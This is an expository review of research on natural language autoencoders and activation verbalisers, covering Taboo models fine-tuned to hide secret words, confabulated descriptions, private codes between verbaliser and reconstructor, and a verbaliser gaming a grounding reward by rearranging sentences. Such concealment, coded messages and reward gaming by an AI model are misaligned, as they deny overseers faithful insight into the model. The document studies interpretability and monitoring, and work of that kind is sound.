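Subtracting one model's activation from another's should isolate what fine-tuning changed, but an NLA is trained only on whole activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* first tests whether arithmetic on activations produces sensible text, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The researchers subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman" and had the verbaliser describe the result. Across about 30,000 such combinations and four target models, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected fourth word when the activations came from the words themselves.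 The subtracted word almost never appeared. When the third word alone never suggested the answer, the combination still produced it 77% to 82% of the time.

Training a new NLA for each fine-tuned model would be too expensive, so the researchers also tested existing NLAs on fine-tuned models. The FVE hardly fell for lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, and often rose. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts about the secret word, though only to about the level of the original Qwen model. The NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen trained on more than 5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports successful reuse. On twelve Taboo models, verbalisers trained only on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

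Verbalisers recovered most of the secret words when they described the differences between Taboo models and the originals. The best positions came before the user's message, so this worked without a special prompt and before the fine-tuned model had written anything. Controls are necessary because the verbalisers often mentioned one word, "book", for models with other secret words too, so finding it where it was the right answer is weak evidence.

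The researchers then continued the reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On Taboo models held out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen, the share that named other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbaliser had not simply learned to list likely words.

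The method was less successful at identifying broad changes. An AI agent used the descriptions to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning for three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, and scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. It scored 1.80 when it could only ask the models questions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that needs no trained verbaliser. The descriptions tended to open with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing, so the agent concentrated on the format and seldom identified the harmful advice.

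### What longer training improves and what it harms

FVE can rise without descriptions improving in every respect. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the NLA, over 500 iterations. Every ability they tracked improved greatly in the first 100 iterations, but the results then diverged.

| What the description should reveal | Change after iteration 100 |
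|---|---|
| The secret word of a Taboo model | Improves for most of training |
| A concept added to the activations | Improves for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| The age of a blog's author | Little change |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem | Declines |
| When a passage of prose was written | Declines |

In the maths test, the target model had to answer without writing any working. A language model then judged whether the description mentioned a method that could have produced the answer. The prose passages dated from 1700 to 1920, and the task was to identify which of three periods each came from.

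Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different explanation for each pattern. For the abilities that did not change, the activations may contain no more of the information. Age is a plausible example, because even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 found it harder to infer from the text than the period or the writer's native language. For the abilities that declined, the information is probably present but does little to help reconstruct layer 24. Space in a description is limited, so details that reduce the reconstruction error can displace ones that an investigator would find more useful. Abilities that were still improving might benefit from more training.

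Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that scores improved overall on all five of their tests during training, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Their tests and target models were different, so the two sets of results don't conflict. They also fine-tuned verbalisers from four stages of NLA training to answer questions, as an oracle does. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 without NLA training, but the one taken straight after the warm start sometimes beat those with reinforcement learning. Training a model to reproduce the text before an activation often prepared it just as well and took less compute.

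Deciding when to stop training an NLA is difficult in practice, because the version with the highest FVE may be the best at finding a secret word but worse than an earlier version at showing how the target model solved a maths problem.

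## Whether a description draws on the activation or on other knowledge

A verbaliser can give a correct answer without relying on anything the target model inferred. For example, a target model might process the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a verbaliser that receives the activations might correctly name the currency as the New Zealand dollar. This answer alone doesn't show how the verbaliser produced it. The target model may have retrieved the currency, and the verbaliser may have found it in the activations. But the verbaliser could also have recovered the words "New Zealand" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, or it might have guessed "dollar" without using the activations.

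*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these sources. It calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its output. The input text isn't privileged, because anyone who runs the target model already has it. A description that only restates the input may be accurate, but it gives no reason to use a verbaliser.

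### Questions that the text alone can answer

Li and colleagues began with six tests of factual recall that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalisers. Each item pairs a short phrase with a question about something it mentions, such as which company makes a product or which sport an athlete plays. Llama-3.1-8B was both the target model and the verbaliser. The researchers tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and a verbaliser trained on Pan and colleagues' question-answering data. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the phrase and the question, but no activations.

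With Llama, the trained verbaliser averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the text-only model 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel.

The text-only model scored the same as the trained verbaliser, so a high score on these tests is no evidence of privileged information. The verbaliser may still have used the target model's computations. All the models started as Llama, so they have much the same factual knowledge and would give many of the same answers either way.

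### Rebuilding the input from the activations

The text-only model had the exact input, while the verbaliser had only activations. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. They trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions using the rebuilt text and no activations.

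With the activations from every position, the rebuilt text was nearly word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The answers were about as accurate as those from the original text:

| Question | Trained verbaliser | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A dish's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
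| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The verbaliser did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes, which could be a sign of privileged information. The scoring could also explain the difference, because it only checked the first 20 tokens for the answer. The text-only model tended to write longer replies, so it sometimes didn't reach the answer within that limit.

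Patchscopes uses a single activation, which contains much less of the text. The best model at rebuilding the text from one activation scored only 13 on BLEU, and turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". A mistake like this can still preserve the answer to some questions, since both are soccer stadiums. Answers from these rebuilt texts were right about 31% of the time on average. Patchscopes was right 38% of the time, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the verbaliser, and any correct attempt counted. With one attempt from layer 15, it was right about 10% of the time.

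This experiment shows that a verbaliser could do well on these tests by recovering the input, a strategy researchers call text inversion. It can't show that verbalisers actually do this. Testing that requires questions to which the target model and the verbaliser would give different answers.

### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In the original version, these details fitted the person's name. Mohammad Aziz, for example, came from Pakistan and liked biryani and cricket. They fine-tuned a target model on 36,000 biographies and interviews about these people, texts the verbaliser never saw. They then gave the target model only "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the verbaliser about the activations.

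The trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a text-only model. With Ministral, the figures were 100% and 3%. These results alone do not show that the verbaliser had found what the target model had learned.

The researchers then shuffled the facts among the people, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France and liked skiing, and trained another target model on the shuffled facts. The table shows how often the Llama verbaliser's answers matched the facts this target model had learned, and how often they matched the original ones.

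| Attribute | Matched what the target learned | Matched the original version |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% |
| Music | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% |

Neither model had learned the original facts from the biographies, but one would guess them from the names. The verbaliser had evidently recovered the name and guessed the other facts from it. With Ministral, accuracy on countries fell from 100% to 1% after the shuffle.

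In a third version, all the names and facts were made up. For example, a person called Thexyx Wyryx lives in Lumina and eats braiseroast. The target model could complete between 50% and 92% of these facts, depending on the attribute, when given the start of a sentence about the person. Both verbalisation methods scored zero on all six attributes.

Another possible explanation for that zero is that the activations did not represent the facts clearly, as with the fictional people used to test oracles. Li and colleagues checked this with probes on a larger set of 200 made-up people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The probes were right 18% to 38% of the time. Guessing among ten equally common values would be right 10% of the time, so the activations probably contained some of the facts, but not clearly. The shuffled version is stronger evidence against the verbaliser, because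 in that test the verbaliser gave specific answers that contradicted what the target model had learned.

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the mismatch by training the verbaliser on facts about the made-up people and having it describe activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A verbaliser that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero, but the trained verbaliser averaged 27% across the six attributes, slightly more than the 24% it had averaged with a target model that did know the facts. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, since there were so few possible values.

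These experiments covered only two methods and models with about 8 billion parameters, so they don't settle the question for activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles can recover some fine-tuned information that is absent from the input. But oracles can also answer from their own knowledge. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked an oracle what Qwen3 was hiding when it gave censored answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it had learned about the same events. On some prompts, it revealed more without activations than with them. Training it to answer questions seems to have weakened the censorship.

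### The same words with different internal states

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change what the target model represents. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with Taboo models. For each of four base models, the researchers gave identical prompts to three copies, each fine-tuned to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). None of these words appeared in the prompts. At positions where the text was the same for all three copies, the verbaliser named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

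The information in these answers must have come from the activations. Text inversion can't explain the result, because the same text led to three different answers. The verbaliser's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the verbaliser was trained only on the base model and had no information about any copy's hidden word.

Jakkli and colleagues had a similar success with an oracle. They added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, too weakly to change its writing noticeably. The oracle detected the change to the activations, but a language model that read only the text found nothing unusual.

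Jakkli and colleagues' other tests were less encouraging. In one, they gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. From its reasoning, they collected 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that didn't reveal which kind of problem it was working on. When the oracle received the activations from these phrases, it gave the same answer for the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases. They don't report a probe that could show whether the activations at these phrases differed in a relevant way, so the oracle may have failed partly because the activations lacked the information it needed.

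They also edited earlier steps in a model's reasoning while leaving the words at the tested position unchanged. In one example, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the tested position. Across 15 edited examples, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that position. The oracle was using the activations, but perhaps only to recover nearby text.

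The successes may have been easier cases. Fine-tuning a model to hide one word, or adding a direction to its activations, could leave a much stronger trace than an ordinary model's uncertainty about a maths problem.

### What a model represents but can't report

Bazzani and Mossing searched an ordinary model for latent knowledge, which is information that a model represents but can't or won't state when asked. They chose three properties of a text that should help a model predict the next word but that assistant training had probably not taught it to report. One was the writer's native language, which may affect which articles and prepositions they use in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the property being tested.

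| Property | Documents | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's native language | 849 English essays | Nine languages |
| Period of writing | 996 prose excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 |
| Writer's age | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 and over |

Qwen3-8B answered questions about each property, once from the document and once from an NLA's descriptions of the activations at four to eight random positions. Bazzani and Mossing worded each question in 32 ways, because a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

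The text-only baseline is more informative here than in the factual-recall tests, because Qwen did worse with the text alone than with the descriptions. The same model answered the questions in both conditions, and the verbaliser had also started as a copy of it. If Qwen could have worked out the writer's native language by reading the essay, the descriptions should have given it no advantage. The most natural explanation is that Qwen's activations represented the writer's native language while it processed the essay, but Qwen could not state it when asked.

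However, the summaries for the verbaliser's warm start came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had read the texts. This may have taught the verbaliser to infer things about writers that an untrained Qwen would miss, even if it was working from recovered text. One could test this by training another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text instead of the activations and giving it the same questions, but Bazzani and Mossing don't report such a test. Qwen also received eight descriptions for each position, which gave it several chances to find the right clue.

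The result also depends on how capable the target model is. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen. If a target model could name the right native language for 90% of essays when asked, descriptions of its activations could add at most ten percentage points, and a correct description would seldom reveal anything the model couldn't have stated itself. For such models, Bazzani and Mossing recommend finding new properties that the models use for prediction but can't reliably report. Information is therefore "latent" only relative to a particular model. Someone who wanted to know these writers' native language could give the essays to Opus.

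Questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances are harder to answer from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested whether descriptions reveal if a black square in a multiple-choice quiz marks the right answers, which a capable reader could check from the quiz. Bazzani and Mossing instead tested whether descriptions reveal if a misplaced square caused Qwen's wrong answer, which they determined by removing the square and seeing whether Qwen then answered correctly. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA clearly helped on this test, perhaps because activations contain little information about what a model would do if its input were different. *Would this change your answer?* similarly reports that an AI agent predicted the effects of edits to a prompt no better with oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than by reading the transcript alone.

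### Controls for a convincing test

Testing whether a description draws on the activation requires at least a text-only baseline, and the text-only model needs as many attempts as the verbaliser. In the shuffled version of Li and colleagues' experiment, Patchscopes correctly identified 24% of favourite sports and 27% of board games, far more than an ordinary text-only model. But when the researchers gave a text-only model 32 attempts too, it got 19% right on both, so most of Patchscopes' apparent advantage had come from the number of guesses.

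An inverted-input baseline should reconstruct the text from exactly the activations that the verbaliser receives. This matters most when the verbaliser receives only one activation, because the full text then contains far more information than the verbaliser could recover. A verbaliser that does worse than a model given the full text might still do better than a model given only the reconstructed text, which would be some evidence that the verbaliser uses more than the input.

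To test for mismatched knowledge, researchers need facts that the target model has learned and the verbaliser has not, preferably facts that contradict what the verbaliser would guess. They should also use a probe to check that the activations contain these facts, since otherwise a score of zero is hard to interpret. A verbaliser from a different model family would have somewhat different knowledge without special training, but reading activations across families doesn't yet work well. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six factual-recall tests, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama verbaliser.

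Finally, researchers can repeat Jo's check with activations from the wrong input or the wrong model, and count how often the "right" answer still appears. The question's wording has to stay the same, because the wording alone can prompt the answer. When one of Li and colleagues' questions stated that the currency had to be the shekel, the trained verbaliser agreed, although the activations came from the phrase about the New Zealand coin. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B Taboo models that were hiding some other word. If it appeared in 50% of the descriptions of the model that was hiding "book", only the ten-point difference could count as evidence that the verbaliser had found the secret.

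## Whether the individual statements in a description are true

A verbaliser can draw on the activation and still get many things wrong. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target model was processing a text about Korean historical records. The description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, as a source in the text, but the text didn't mention it. Researchers call a fluent false statement like this a confabulation. Anyone with the text can catch this error, but they couldn't use the text to catch an equally convincing false statement about what the model was planning.

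### Why false text can rebuild an activation

The reconstruction reward never checks whether a statement is true. Suppose the toy activation (0.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1) comes from a passage about King Jungjong of Korea, and the reconstructor processes three descriptions:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A history of Korea under King Jungjong | (0.7, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1) | 0.05 |
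| A history of Korea under King Sejong | (0.7, −0.5, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.06 |
| A recipe for apple cake | (0.1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.10 |

Getting the subject right reduces the error by more than 1, while naming the right king reduces it by only another 0.01. With a slightly different reconstructor, naming the wrong king might even give a lower error than naming the right one. Naming the wrong king may also give a lower error than naming none, because "King Sejong" still indicates that the text is about Korean royalty.

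The NLA trained on deliberately false summaries in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* is an extreme case. A language-model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims true, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary NLA, although its FVE was almost as high. A few true statements may account for most of the reconstruction. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about that word matters far more for reconstruction than the rest of the description. An NLA trained on this paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the ordinary NLA's 0.70.

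### Picking out an activation and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. In its example, one part of a description links the activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the words, deleting the explanation, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the explanation does improve the score, it does so by moving the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. Changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour would be a better test, because a false explanation would predict the wrong behaviour.

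Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their objective doesn't require a description to be related in meaning to the activation. They recommend reading descriptions for themes and use other methods to confirm what they find. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these precautions but are more critical of how Anthropic presented the method to the public. In its announcement, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

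Researchers still disagree about whether these precautions are enough. Šekrst and Geld point out that other methods can confirm that a model planned a rhyme, but that nobody has an independent record of what a model believes when it hides an objective or suspects it is being tested. A researcher who follows the advice to confirm each finding may be unable to do so in the cases that matter most.

One objection to Šekrst and Geld's argument comes from a steering experiment. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, the resulting direction changed the target model's answers, so words about a model's reasons can affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only selects a different region of activation space, and that the useful evidence came from the model's behaviour rather than the reconstruction score.

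Their argument shows that a false description can score well, but not how often this happens. If false statements usually made the reconstruction much worse, the score would still be a useful guide to the truth. Researchers can measure whether they do, at least for statements about the input.

### Themes, names and details

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims about the text, then judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. Its judgements were generally reliable, but some were wrong.

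*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that broad claims were right more often than specific ones. The judge accepted 64% of claims about themes, such as the text being about Joseon records, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

Repeated claims were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim from the final one. Repetition is useful evidence, but the descriptions aren't independent, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbaliser describes them all. Some verbalisers often mentioned "book" for Taboo models that were hiding other words, and a verbaliser with an error like that could repeat it at every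 position.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The quality of the reconstruction therefore depends somewhat on whether the claims are true, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

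Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence that the score measures closeness, since a test of truth would penalise all false claims equally. That standard seems too strict, because a useful test could penalise "King Sejong" less than "apple cake". They argue more persuasively that if true claims scored much higher than false ones, longer training should have reduced confabulation, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

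*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning, while FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but made true claims much more often. This is a reason not to use FVE to decide which of two NLAs makes true claims more often, although the comparison isn't controlled, because the target models, texts and judges differed.

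### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative. The score for a description is

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and the wrong real ones, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A claim c is grounded if

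r(description) − r(description with c reversed) > τ

where τ is a threshold, usually 0.05.

Dingeto trained a small model on stories made from a template, so that the truth was known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The activation came after the name, place and object but before the last two events. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and that she later painted and found a shell.

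| Claim | True? | Drop in score when reversed | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 | No |

The description scored 0.94, which would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.952 if the floor were 0.20. Suppose that replacing "Mia" with another name reduces the similarity to 0.944. The score is then (0.944 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.93. This drop of 0.01 is less than 0.05, so the claim is ungrounded even though it is true. The false claim about the market is grounded. Grounding measures whether the reconstructor relies on a claim, so establishing whether the claim is true requires a separate check.

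Dingeto then audited 1,517 specific claims by a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The descriptions reconstructed the activations well, with an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded (95% interval 1.5% to 2.9%). With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the grounded share was 4.2% and 1.6%. The result depends on careful editing. The audit used a language model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. Another model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times more common.

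Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that do reflect the activation. In a check with topics that the activations definitely encoded, reconstruction recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at a similar rate, the real figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. This correction is rough because topics and specific facts may behave differently.

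The figure may be low partly because the activations contain few of these facts. Probes recovered the general topic from a single activation about 18% of the time after correction for chance, but specific facts only about 6% of the time. A verbaliser that names a person or place may therefore be adding a detail that the activation doesn't specify.

The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an apparently opposite result. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in 400 descriptions with others of the same kind reduced FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles reduced it by only 0.072. In one description, changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" to "Austin" made the reconstruction much worse. Yet about 90% of the original names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input.

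Overlap between specific claims would explain why confabulated details can matter for reconstruction as a group when hardly any of them do alone. "Redmond" and "Bing Maps" both suggest Microsoft, so one can make up for the loss of the other, but changing both removes the connection to Microsoft. The false names may carry useful information about the general subject.

### Telling a true description from a similar false one

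In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) separates identification (matching a description to the right activation) from discrimination (telling a true description of that activation from a false one). Natural language autoencoder (NLA) training never compares true and false descriptions, so Denamganaï predicted that NLAs would be good at identification and poor at discrimination.

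The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from near the end of real chatbot conversations. In place of a human reader, the NLA's reconstructor converted each candidate description into an activation, and the description whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. This setup should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and a human reader would have no real activation to compare with.

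For 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model change one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept the rewrites that a judge confirmed had a different meaning. The original won only 60.2% of the time against these rewrites (35 conversations, standard error 6.7%). The 95% interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes the 50% expected from guessing.

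The geometry helps to explain this result. The reconstructor's estimate was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

which is an increase of only 0.06 degrees, the same as Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Substituting a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

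There may still be a weak signal of truth. When Denamganaï swapped single words without trying to make a claim false, the original won 48% to 51% of comparisons, slightly less often than it beat the false rewrites. But the ranges overlap, and the experiment used only one NLA and one random seed.

A larger problem is that Denamganaï treats the verbaliser's own description as the true one. Since NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B make so many false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no correct winner. If this happened in half the conversations and the original won half of those, it would have to win about 70% of the others to reach the same average. The result is therefore good evidence that the score barely responds to small changes, but it may underestimate how well the NLA separates true claims from false ones.

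The perfect identification score is also weak evidence that the individual statements are true, because a rough summary is enough to tell one conversation from another. Denamganaï cites a similar result by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev saw this mostly as a sign that the verbaliser and reconstructor were working together, and found that probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

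### Private codes

A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together could use words in ways that no other reader would understand. In the story about Mia, the activation came from before the event that "paint" was supposed to describe, so it could not have contained that event. Yet reversing "paint" damaged the reconstruction more than reversing any other claim. The word had apparently become a signal for something else. Dingeto calls this kind of signal a private code.

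Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on template stories. In each run, at least one kind of claim was grounded more often than it was true, by 30 to 80 percentage points. To check that the code was specific to the pair, Dingeto trained a separate reconstructor that never processed the pair's descriptions. With this reconstructor, the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the separate reconstructor was not simply worse.

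Tests on larger models have found little sign of private wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions from their Claude NLAs, reordered their paragraphs and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions lowered FVE more, but these edits also removed information. Dingeto found that descriptions from the released Qwen NLA kept 89% of their score when paraphrased, but only 4% when their content words were hidden.

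Denamganaï had another model paraphrase descriptions and measured how far this moved the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of how far swapping in a different conversation's description moved it. The median was 2.1%. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, which isn't surprising, since word order matters in ordinary English too. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. Denamganaï also cites Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions from another model's verbaliser, though with some loss. This would be difficult if the descriptions relied mainly on a private code.

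Paraphrase tests can miss a code that uses false content instead of unusual wording. If the false claim "she goes on to paint" signals that a story has a forest in it, the paraphrase "she later makes a picture" might keep the signal because it keeps the claim. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that the false claims of the NLA trained on false summaries may vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. Given the paraphrase tests, these NLAs probably don't depend on unusual wording, but the tests don't show how much the NLAs depend on false statements.

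### Training against false claims

One response is to add truth to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing trained their improved NLA for 500 iterations as usual, then for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge compared each description with the text before the activation and with four possible continuations written by the target model. It then gave a score s from 1 to 9, and the reward changed by

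β × (s − 5) / 4

With β = 0.0213, a score of 9 added 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 5 added nothing, and a score of 1 subtracted 0.0213. These amounts are small, but reconstruction errors for the same activation also differ little, so the judge's scores accounted for roughly half of the variation in reward.

This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The NLA became worse at revealing concepts the researchers had added to the activations, but showed no other meaningful decline.

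When Bazzani and Mossing used the judge throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. One text announced an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, in a "likely university setting", which is more accurate but less informative. Using the judge only briefly avoided most of this vagueness, and the vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

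*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* used a simpler check, an extra reward equal to the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also occurred in the input. If a description mentioned "Jake" and "17" but the input contained only "Jake", the score was 0.5. Over 800 steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The false details were therefore not needed for reconstruction, at least at this fairly low FVE. A verbaliser could raise this score by copying names from the input or by mentioning only the safest ones. Its descriptions would then be more accurate but could tell a reader less about anything beyond the text.

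Rewarding grounding directly was less successful. Dingeto tried this in two ways, and both raised the reward without increasing the share of grounded claims in a separate audit. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions reduced the rate of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Dingeto prefers training the target model itself so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations.

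### Claims about the input and claims about reasoning

Almost all these measurements concern statements about the input. Denamganaï distinguishes these from statements about what an activation encodes and statements about the wider process that produced it, such as the model's plans. The conversation determines whether "The user is asking about trademarks" is true. But "The model intends to avoid the question" may be false even if the model does avoid it, because the model might lack the information to answer.

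Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their confabulation results apply only to claims about the input. Claims about reasoning could be less reliable, because the verbaliser's warm start came from another model's guesses about that reasoning. They could also be more reliable, if they are more like claims about broad themes than claims about names and quotations. Šekrst and Geld recommend treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the rate for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but the rate for uncheckable claims could be lower.

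Šekrst and Geld also propose steering with edited descriptions as a partial check on claims about reasoning. If editing a claim hardly changes the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If the activation clearly changes, a researcher can steer the target model with that change and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the claim. This test would rule out some claims, but passing it would not show that the original description was true, as with the edited couplet.

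A description may remain uncertain even after its link to behaviour is confirmed. For example, a verbaliser might mention a test less often when researchers make a prompt more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation might represent the model's belief that it is being tested, or only how artificial the prompt looks. Making the prompt more realistic would change both in the same way.

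Factuality training doesn't solve this problem. Bazzani and Mossing told their judge not to reward or penalise claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. Training could therefore make a verbaliser more accurate about the text without making it more accurate about the model's reasoning. A reader who finds the names and quotations correct might then trust the rest of the description more than the evidence justifies.

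## What descriptions of activations add to an investigation

An investigator can use a description without believing it. If it mentions something unexpected, they can check for it with another method and drop the idea if they find nothing. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026.

### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, a user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they were awake at 3 a.m. drinking vodka. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes a verbaliser's description of each token in the message. At "next", before any mention of vodka, the verbaliser wrote that "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described the text as possibly broken English translated from Russian. The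 card calls this verbaliser an activation oracle, but it wrote free-form text instead of answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the case as a use of NLAs.

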